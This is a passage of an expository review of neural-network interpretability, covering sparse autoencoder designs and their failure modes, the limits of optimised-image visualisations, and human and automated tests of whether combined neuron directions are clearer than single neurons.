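The encoder weights **w** and the decoder direction **d** of a feature do different jobs. The encoder weights determine when the feature is active, and the decoder direction is what an active feature adds to the activations. In the table, an ideal autoencoder with two features would have these values:

| Feature | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
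| Cat | (1.41, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Car | (0, 0, 1.41) | (0, 0.71, 0.71) |

For the cat picture, the cat feature has a strength of 1.41 × 4 = 5.66, and the decoder turns this back into (4, 4, 0). The two directions for "cat" are 45 degrees apart. A cat raises neuron 2, so the decoder direction has to include it, but cars raise neuron 2 as well, so the encoder does better to ignore it. (Other encoder weights would also work here, including ones with a negative weight on neuron 3.)

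The difference matters when visualising a feature. The car picture has a dot product of 2.83 with the decoder direction for "cat", even though the cat feature is at zero. An image optimised for this dot product could therefore contain parts of a car. To see what activates a feature, it is better to rank or optimise images by the encoder's output. The decoder direction is used for adding the feature to a layer's activations and observing how the network responds.

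### How the encoder limits what one can find

The penalty on strengths also makes the learned strengths too small. For a single feature with true strength x and learned strength z, the loss is (x − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = x − λ/2. With λ = 1, the cat's strength would be 5.16 instead of 5.66. Later designs try to avoid this shrinkage. According to Barez and colleagues, gated autoencoders use one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another for its strength. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature and pass on the full value above it. Top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features, with k often between 32 and 150. Batch top-k autoencoders apply the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others.

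These designs also differ in which features they can detect. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that a feature with a ReLU or JumpReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. It can match a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else.

No choice of weights works for one combination in the table. Suppose a feature should be active when a cat and a car appear together, but not when either appears alone. The weights define a flat boundary between active and inactive, so if two points are on the same side, the point halfway between them is too. The feature would have to be active for (3, 6, 3) and (1, 2, 1), and therefore also for (2, 4, 2), which is halfway between them. But (2, 4, 2) is also halfway between the cat picture and the car picture, which should both be inactive, so it would have to be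 inactive as well.

A top-k encoder can solve it because it keeps only the k features with the highest scores. With k set to 1 and directions for cat, car, and cat and car together, the cat picture scores 5.66 along the cat direction and 4.90 along the joint one, so the encoder keeps "cat". The first joint picture scores 6.36 for cat, 6.36 for car and 7.35 for the combination, so the encoder keeps the combination, as it also does in fog. The encoder now picks the direction closest in angle to the input. The drawback is that k is the same for every input, however simple or complicated.

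Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial data. They placed clusters of points in a plane so that a straight line could separate some clusters from the rest but not others. For each cluster, they calculated the F1 score of the feature that matched it best. This score is 1 only if the feature is active on all the cluster's points and nowhere else. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders reached 1 for a separable cluster and no more than 0.5 for one that no line could separate. In a second experiment, five clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. A top-k autoencoder captured 80 per cent of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the number of the cluster's dimensions.

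They then designed SpaDE, an encoder without these limits. It measures the squared distance from the activation vector to each of a set of learned reference points, instead of taking dot products. A function called sparsemax turns these distances into strengths that add up to 1. The nearest points get the largest strengths, and most points get exactly zero. SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 for both clusters in the plane. They also tested the encoders on activations from DINOv2, a vision network, for photographs from ten classes. SpaDE's best features matched the classes more closely than those of the other designs, and they matched four classes perfectly, including French horns and petrol pumps.

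Each SpaDE feature responds to activations near a certain point, so it depends on an activation vector's length as well as its direction. Doubling the vector can switch a feature off. This suits the cases from earlier sections in which an activation's length affects the network's answer. But Hindupur and colleagues studied concepts that exclude one another, so their results don't show how SpaDE would treat a photograph with both a cat and a car. They also warn that SpaDE's features can become too narrow, and they don't claim that SpaDE is the best design in general.

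### Splitting, merging and unstable features

The user must choose how many features an autoencoder has. Barez and colleagues list sizes from 2 to 16 times the number of values in the layer, depending on where in the network it is. With more features, a feature for a broad concept often splits into several narrower ones. A feature for the word "bank" might split into "investment bank" and "river bank", which is an improvement. But it might also split into features that respond to the word regardless of its meaning. There is no size at which the list of features is clearly complete.

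Features can also merge, and the preference for sparse solutions makes this more likely. In the table, separate features for cat and car represent the picture (3, 6, 3) with strengths of 4.24 each, for a penalty of 8.49λ. A single feature along the joint direction rebuilds the activations just as well with a strength of 7.35, for a penalty of 7.35λ. A limit on the number of active features has the same effect, since one feature can replace two. If a combination is common and the encoder can detect it, training may favor a direction for the combination over directions for its parts.

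A related failure is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a general feature for words that start with S, which may stay inactive on "short" because a feature for that particular word has taken on part of the general feature's direction. Looking at the general feature's most active examples can't reveal the problem, because those words may all start with S. One way to detect absorption in a feature found without labels is to train a linear classifier on labelled examples of the same concept and look for inputs on which the classifier responds but the feature doesn't.

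Some features never become active after training, and in a poorly tuned autoencoder these can make up 10 to 50 per cent of the total. Others are near copies of one another. To remedy this, researchers usually restart the inactive features from examples that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, and begin training with a weaker penalty.

Autoencoders find different features from run to run, which is the most serious problem for someone who wants to know a layer's real features. Two autoencoders with the same design and training data but different random starting weights often share fewer than half of their features, according to the research that Barez and colleagues summarise. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a good deal. Broader groups of related features may also be more stable than the individual features in them. One theoretical explanation is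 that unique recovery requires the true directions to be close to perpendicular, and a language model's features probably overlap too much for that.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raise the further objection that a dictionary could meet all the usual criteria without containing a single recognisable concept. Researchers usually judge a dictionary by whether it has many more directions than neurons, whether these are nearly perpendicular, and whether few are active at once. None of these criteria measures whether people can understand the directions, so a direction from a sparse autoencoder still needs testing. Barez and colleagues recommend removing it to see whether the concept disappears from the network's behaviour, activating it to see whether the concept appears, and checking that nothing else changes.

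### Amending or replacing the sparse autoencoder

Several recent methods still learn sparse features but change what those features must reconstruct. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its features describe a step of the computation instead of a single state. Because its encoder and decoder directions belong to different sets of activations, the direction a feature reads must be distinguished from the direction it writes. A crosscoder learns one set of features for several layers, with a separate decoder direction for each layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers. When researchers replaced all the MLP outputs of an 18-layer language model with reconstructions from a cross-layer transcoder, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for only about half of the prompts.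 Barez and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and that matching the original model exactly requires corrections for each prompt.

Older methods have also performed better than many researchers expected. Semi-non-negative factorisation keeps the amounts in Z non-negative but lets the directions in F have negative weights, so it also works where activations can be negative. Shafran and colleagues (2026) found it competitive with sparse autoencoders in small tests. Independent component analysis looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent of one another. Liu and Han (2026) found that it can perform about as well as a sparse autoencoder, and they attribute its earlier poor results to implementations that didn't suit the size and statistics of neural networks' activations. Standard independent component analysis finds no more directions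 than there are neurons. If these results hold in larger tests, at least some of what sparse autoencoders find doesn't depend on a very large dictionary.

A method can also combine labels with automatic search. Chiaburu and colleagues mention Concept-SAE (Ding and colleagues, 2025), which steers an autoencoder's training towards concepts the user has defined.

A more radical option is to change the network itself. Miller and colleagues (2026) continue to train a language model together with its autoencoder and force the feature directions to be perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover reliably, but they belong to the altered model and not necessarily to the original. Gao and colleagues (2026) train language models from scratch with most weights set to zero, in some cases more than 99 per cent. Each neuron then receives input from far fewer others, and small groups of neurons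 can account for particular abilities. At a given size, a model with fewer non-zero weights performs worse, and it is still difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. But there is less need to search for directions in these models, because their neurons are easier to interpret.

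## Are combined directions more interpretable than neurons, and how can one tell?

None of the methods for finding directions checks whether people find those directions clearer than single neurons. Researchers have tested this with optimised images, experiments with people and automated scores, all of which can mislead.

### Does a network treat an optimised image like a photograph?

An optimised image can explain how a network handles photographs only if the network handles both in a similar way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on an ordinary GoogLeNet. They chose the output neurons because each responds to a known class, and made an optimised image for each with the 2017 method. They compared the activations from this image in every earlier layer with those from photographs of the same class.

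Their measure was a rank correlation between two sets of activations. They rescaled it so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average, and two photographs of different classes score 0. Suppose that the correlation is 0.6 between two cat photographs, 0.2 between a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.3 between a cat photograph and the optimised cat. The optimised image then scores

(0.3 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25

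The optimised images scored about 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, meaning that in these layers an optimised cat was no more similar to a real cat than a real aeroplane was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

In the earliest layers this may not matter, since a useful picture of a cat doesn't need the fine texture of a photograph. But GoogLeNet's middle layers have channels for things like wheels and dogs, and one would expect a good picture of a class to activate the channels for its parts. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes natural ones. The experiment covers only output neurons. An image for a middle-layer channel passes through fewer layers before reaching its target, so its score could be better or worse.

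They also showed that someone who controls a network can change what its optimised images show while barely changing how it handles photographs.

### What the two extremes leave open

In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on how much one can learn about a unit from optimised images. Suppose a researcher knows which inputs activate a unit most and least, and the two activations, and wants to predict the activation for some other input. Guessing the midpoint of the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. If the researcher knows only that the unit is part of a neural network, no other rule guarantees a smaller error.

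Even a plain weighted sum can leave its behaviour open. Take two units with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

p = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

q = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Units p and q both have their maximum of 1 at the input (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their optimised inputs are identical. But for the input (1, 0), p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. The optimised input shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

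In this example one can't even tell whether the activation for a new input will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The theorem also rules out this weaker prediction for neural networks in general, unless one knows that the unit's activation changes only slowly as the input changes.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee based on the extremes alone, but it doesn't measure how often the pictures mislead people in practice. A researcher who also looks at photographs with moderate activations has more information than the theorem covers. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and always combining them with other evidence, such as dataset examples.

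### Testing units on people

Most experiments with people use a version of the same task. The right of the screen shows nine images that activate a unit strongly, and the left shows nine that activate it weakly. Two new images appear between them, and the participant tries to pick the one that also activates the unit strongly. Someone who sees no pattern has a 50 per cent chance of being right.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, trace this task to Borowski and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021 to test neurons in GoogLeNet and concluded that photographs helped people more than optimised images did. Zimmermann and colleagues then tried a more causal task, in which participants predicted how a change to an image, such as covering part of it, would alter a unit's activation. Optimised images could improve these predictions, but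 had little advantage over photographs.

These results weaken the case for relying on images made by gradient ascent to interpret either neurons or combinations of them. Such an image can still show whether a unit responds to a baseball or only to its stitching, which photographs of baseballs cannot do. But nine photographs are hard to improve on for recognising what else will activate the unit.

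### Making the pictures look more natural

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, tried to improve feature visualisations by searching for an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of real reference images, instead of one that maximises an activation. For an output neuron, the reference images can be photographs from its class.

VITAL compares two distributions by sorting both lists of activations and matching them by rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions of the generated image, and the reference images typically have 0, 2 and 4 in some order. The targets for the three positions are then 4, 0 and 2, and the loss is the average squared difference, which is 1 here. Filling the picture with copies of one pattern would produce far too many high activations, so this objective discourages the repetition common in older methods.

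For neurons inside the network, matching distributions can add things that often appear alongside the feature the neuron detects. If most photographs of a bird's beak also show grass, the method would add grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron. This also works for a combination of neurons, because the estimate can start from the direction's weights.

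The test of how recognisable the images were was how often CLIP could name their class. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, CLIP was right for 67 per cent of VITAL's images, 7 per cent of those from the 2017 method and 13 per cent of those from MACO, a newer method, compared with 69 per cent of real photographs. For ViT-L-16, a network with a different design, CLIP was right more often for VITAL's images (68 per cent) than for photographs (65 per cent).

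These scores show that VITAL's images are much easier to recognise, but they are weaker evidence that the images explain the neuron. The reference images for an output neuron come from the class that CLIP is tested on identifying, so an image could score well because it resembles the references, even if much of its content doesn't affect the neuron. Everything in the images from older methods is there because it raised the activation, but people often can't tell what the images show.

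### Neurons against combinations

Colin and colleagues used the nine-image task to compare neurons with combined directions. Of the 481 people they recruited for three experiments, 392 passed the attention checks and met the other requirements. Each participant saw either 40 neurons or 40 combined directions. The units came from two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, with 80 neurons spread over many layers of each.

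To find a matching direction for each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and used CRAFT, a form of non-negative matrix factorisation, to split the layer's activations for these images into ten parts. They chose the part that was most often the strongest. If the neuron responds to several unrelated things, this direction is meant to isolate one of them.

In the first experiment they noticed a flaw in the task. If the images on the right all show fish and those on the left show dogs, anyone can pick the new image of a fish, whether the unit responds to scales, fins or water. In the later experiments, they therefore chose weakly activating images from the same classes as the strongly activating ones, or from closely related classes where necessary. The results were:

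| Experiment | Network | Neurons, % correct | Combined directions, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, original task | ResNet50 | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| II, matched classes | ResNet50 | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| III, matched classes | VGG16 | 77.1 | 81.5 |

All three differences were statistically significant. They look small partly because guessing alone gives 50 per cent accuracy. If participants recognised the pattern in a share s of trials and guessed in the rest, they would be right in s + (1 − s)/2 of all trials. On this assumption, participants in the second experiment recognised the pattern in 52 per cent of trials for neurons and 70 per cent for directions.

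The directions became easier to interpret in deeper layers of both networks, while neurons showed no reliable trend. This fits the impression from optimised images that single channels become harder to interpret near the output. To check that the directions affect the network's output, Colin and colleagues also estimated how sensitive the output is to each neuron and direction. They found no significant difference between the two in ResNet50, while VGG16's output was slightly more sensitive to directions.

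The choice between neurons and directions also changed which network seemed more interpretable. With neurons, there was no significant difference between ResNet50 and VGG16. With directions, ResNet50 did better, by 85.1 to 81.5 per cent. A possible reason is that ResNet50 spreads its information over more neurons. To measure this, the researchers used an index that is 1 for a direction with all its weight on one neuron, and 0 for one with equal weights on all p neurons in the layer:

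H = (√p − |**d**|₁ / |**d**|) / (√p − 1)

Here |**d**|₁ is the sum of the direction's weights, none of which is negative, and |**d**| is its length. The average index was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer with 256 neurons, a direction with equal weights on 100 of them has an index of 0.40, and one with equal weights on about 86 has 0.45. So these directions are spread over many more neurons than the two or three that someone could pick by hand. Colin and colleagues interpret ResNet50's lower average as a sign of greater superposition, but neither a low index nor polysemantic neurons prove superposition.

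This is the most direct evidence that combinations can be clearer to people than neurons, but it has limits. The researchers acknowledge that matching the classes only partly solved the problem with fish and dogs. The images used to find each direction also seem to be among those used to test it, which would give directions an advantage over neurons. And the researchers didn't compare their results with random directions or untrained networks. Any method that groups images with similar activations will tend to produce sets that look alike, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from what the network has learned.

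### Replacing people with a similarity score

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. One by Zimmermann and colleagues cost $12,000, according to Klindt and colleagues, who rated directions automatically instead. They took the five images that scored highest along a direction and averaged the similarity between them to get its interpretability index, which is high when the images look alike. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which runs two images through a separate trained network and compares their activations.

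To check whether LPIPS matches human judgments, they used it to do the nine-image task. They measured how similar each of the two new images was to its closest match among the nine strongly activating ones, and chose the new image with the closer match. They then compared these choices with people's choices from Zimmermann's experiment on a ResNet50. Agreement reached 0.71 in early layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was worse in later ones. They therefore restricted most of their analysis to the first of the network's four main stages, where the features are fairly simple. Colin and colleagues later found that combining neurons helped least in this stage.

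Researchers compared the 256 neurons in one stage of a ResNet50 with 256 k-means directions. The network was trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The k-means directions had a higher average interpretability index than the neurons, principal components, independent components and non-negative factors. The best sparse autoencoder's average (−0.0188) fell between those of the neurons and the k-means directions (−0.0159). The index has no natural unit, so these averages don't show whether a person would notice the difference.

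Klindt and colleagues also split the neurons into the 128 with the highest index and the 128 with the lowest, and ran k-means on each half. The directions from the two halves scored about equally well. So neurons that look unclear individually can still combine into directions with coherent top images.

The index depends on only five images per direction, so the researchers repeated the nine-image task with images that activated the units less strongly. Accuracy fell for both neurons and directions, but it remained higher for directions at every level of difficulty. This held whether they judged similarity by colour, LPIPS or class, and the advantage was largest for colour.

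k-means directions beat neurons even in an untrained network, so the gap between them is partly a property of the images and the clustering. Training changed the kind of similarity the units followed, from colour towards class. Its effect is therefore clearer in what the directions pick out than in the size of the gap.

### When two neurons are clearer than one

Klindt and colleagues also measured whether adding two neurons makes them clearer. They first rescaled each neuron's activations to have the same average and spread, then calculated for each pair

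synergy = index(a + b) − the higher of index(a) and index(b)

If neuron a has an index of −0.025, neuron b has −0.020 and their sum has −0.017, the synergy is 0.003. Synergy is positive only if the sum has a higher index than both neurons, so pairing an unclear neuron with a clear one isn't enough to make it positive.

Synergy was negative for most pairs, so adding two random neurons usually makes the result less clear, as one would expect if many neurons already have some meaning. But a good fraction of pairs had positive synergy. Synergy was slightly higher on average for neurons that tend to fire together, although some uncorrelated neurons also formed a clear pair. Neurons that were clearer on their own had less to gain from their best partner.

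The measure gives a systematic way to look for sums like the black and white mosaic. But 256 neurons make 32,640 pairs, and an index based on five images will sometimes be high by chance. The pairs with the highest synergy are the most likely to have scores inflated by chance, so they need a second test on images not used in the search.

Klindt and colleagues also tested interpolation by moving in steps from one k-means direction to another and taking the images whose activations lay closest to each intermediate direction. The index was high at both ends and dropped sharply in between. This agrees with the weekday experiments in language models, where few real activations lie between neighbouring days. The result doesn't transfer directly to interpolation between two neurons, because k-means places its directions at the centres of groups of images, while a neuron's axis need not be near any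 group. But it is a reason not to assume that a mixture of two clear directions is clear.

### Explaining and predicting

A more demanding test is to write down what a unit responds to and use this description to predict its activations. OpenAI's labels for GPT-2's neurons came with a score of this kind. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images, to evaluate features from sparse autoencoders:

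1. Divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 patches, and have a captioning model describe each patch in words.
2. Take the ten images that activate a feature most. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, and ask it what the feature responds to.
3. Give the language model this explanation and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation of all 160 patches.
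4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The test covers more than whether the top images look alike, because the language model has to identify where in an image the feature fires. But it can fail for reasons unrelated to the feature, such as a caption that omits the detail that matters. Most of the resulting explanations used rather generic terms. Shuffling the captions as a control lowered the average score from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions do carry relevant information.

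They also checked the score against people. Sixteen participants gave usable answers for two features, which responded to branches and to water. They explained each feature and then predicted its activation for each patch on a scale from 0 to 2. Over 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The language model did better than the average person on both features, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. This supports the method, but the test covered only two features, both easy to name, so it provides little evidence of how the method handles obscure ones.

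### Why the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues then trained 27 sparse autoencoders, covering three designs, three vision networks and three sets of images, and compared several scores. All the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89 to 99 per cent of the variation, but their average explain-and-predict scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can describe the features.

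The other scores were no better as a guide. Two of them, the explain-and-predict score and the monosemanticity score, are meant to measure interpretability. The monosemanticity score is supposed to be high when the images that activate a feature are similar. The two scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with sparsity, reconstruction or how far the directions overlap. The autoencoder with the highest explain-and-predict score had a monosemanticity score of 0.001, among the lowest, and the one with the highest monosemanticity score, 0.106, had an explain-and-predict score of only 0.16.

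Part of this disagreement may come from how the paper defines the monosemanticity score. It scales a feature's activations to between 0 and 1 and calculates

(1 / number of pairs) × Σ a_i a_l S_il, summed over all pairs of images i and l

where S_il is the similarity of the two images. The formula divides by the number of pairs, not by the total weight a_i a_l. Suppose that a feature fires at full strength on 1 per cent of images and that these are all practically identical. Only one pair in 10,000 contributes, so the score can't exceed about 0.0001. A feature that ignores what the images show, and has an average strength of 0.5, gets 0.25 times the average similarity. If that similarity is 0.1, its score is 0.025, or 250 times as high. The score therefore favours features that are active often, whether or not they are coherent.

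This also affects a comparison between features and the raw values of DINOv2, one of the vision networks. In the final layer, the raw values had the higher monosemanticity score (0.060 against 0.050), but the features had the higher explain-and-predict score (0.35 against 0.28). The explain-and-predict result is more informative about interpretability because that score doesn't favour units merely for being active often. Even so, it is only modest evidence that combinations are more interpretable than neurons, because the raw values are axes of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

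The results of tests with people also depend on how interpretability is measured. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) scored six vision models on three measures and compared the scores with how compact the models' activation maps are. More interpretable models tended to have more compact maps on all three measures, but the relation was statistically significant for only one. Six models are too few to tell whether the measures really differ or the other two merely fell short of significance.

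### Comparisons in language models

In language models too, the evidence favors combinations over neurons, but there are few good controls. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated 162 units of a language model, some of them neurons and others directions from a sparse autoencoder. The directions were rated much clearer, but Colin and colleagues point out that a single author did all the rating.

*autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, used OpenAI's automatic labelling method on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Directions from sparse coding scored higher than every alternative in both an MLP block and the residual stream. A unit that rarely fires may be easier to describe, whatever its direction. But the sparse coding directions still scored highest when the post removed the constant that keeps a learned feature at zero on most text, so their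 advantage didn't come only from rarely firing.

More recent research is divided. Chiaburu and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, one on a language model and one on a protein model, as evidence that learned features are clearer than neurons. They also cite several from 2025 and 2026 that found such features fragile or unstable. The average scores they list for earlier studies range from about 0.15 for text to 0.66 for proteins. These scores aren't directly comparable, because different language models wrote the explanations and a better explainer raises the score.

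Two findings make it harder to attribute the difference to what a model has learned. Bricken's group also tested untrained language models and, according to Klindt and colleagues, found combined directions that were clearer than neurons there too. De Varda and colleagues found that the original axes of the residual stream are only slightly better than random ones, so they are easy to beat. MLP neurons are a harder comparison. Arora and colleagues needed about as few neurons as learned features to account for a model's choice of verb form. That result concerns how many units take part in a computation, though, and those units could all be hard to describe even if there are few of them.

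### How to test a combined direction

Suppose someone finds a combination of neurons and thinks it represents cats. The top images and the optimised image all show cats. The studies above suggest four further checks.

The label has to hold over the whole range of activations, on images that played no part in finding the direction or writing the label. These invented figures for 10,000 such images show why:

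| Score, as a share of the maximum | Images | Images that show a cat |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100% | 50 | 48 |
| 50 to 80% | 950 | 570 |
| 20 to 50% | 9,000 | 1,800 |

Of the images that score above 20 per cent of the maximum, only 2,418, or 24 per cent, show a cat. Someone who looks only at the top 50 images will miss this and be almost certain that the direction represents cats. One also has to check the images labelled as cats for any that the direction misses. If the collection has 6,000 of these, 40 per cent of them score above the threshold.

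The next check is to repeat the test on a different collection of images or texts. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, a language model, could seem to share a simple theme in one collection of text and a different theme in another. The same was true of combinations of neurons. Each collection covers only a small part of what people write, so the sentences furthest along a direction may share a theme that has more to do with the collection than with the direction.

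Random directions provide the baseline, but they have to match the direction under test. Shuffling its weights among the neurons keeps the number and size of the weights while breaking their link to particular neurons. If a search produced the direction, the baseline needs a search as well. Suppose that 5 per cent of random directions look coherent. The chance that at least one of 20 does is then

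1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

Researchers should compare the best direction from a search with the best of an equal number of random directions, and with the result of the same search in an untrained network. Whoever judges the images shouldn't know which kind of direction they came from.

Finally, one has to change the activations along the direction and see whether the network's behaviour changes as the label predicts. For a direction **v** of length 1, the following step replaces the score on one input with its average m over many inputs and leaves everything at right angles to **v** unchanged:

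**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **v** − m)**v**

With **a** = (3, 4), **v** = (0.6, 0.8) and m = 2, the score is 5, so **a**′ = (3, 4) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which has a score of 2. If the direction represents cats and the network uses it, replacing **a** with **a**′ should make the network worse at recognising cats and affect other classes much less. A change of the same length along a random direction shows how much damage to expect from the size of the change alone. One should also raise the score by several amounts on images without cats.
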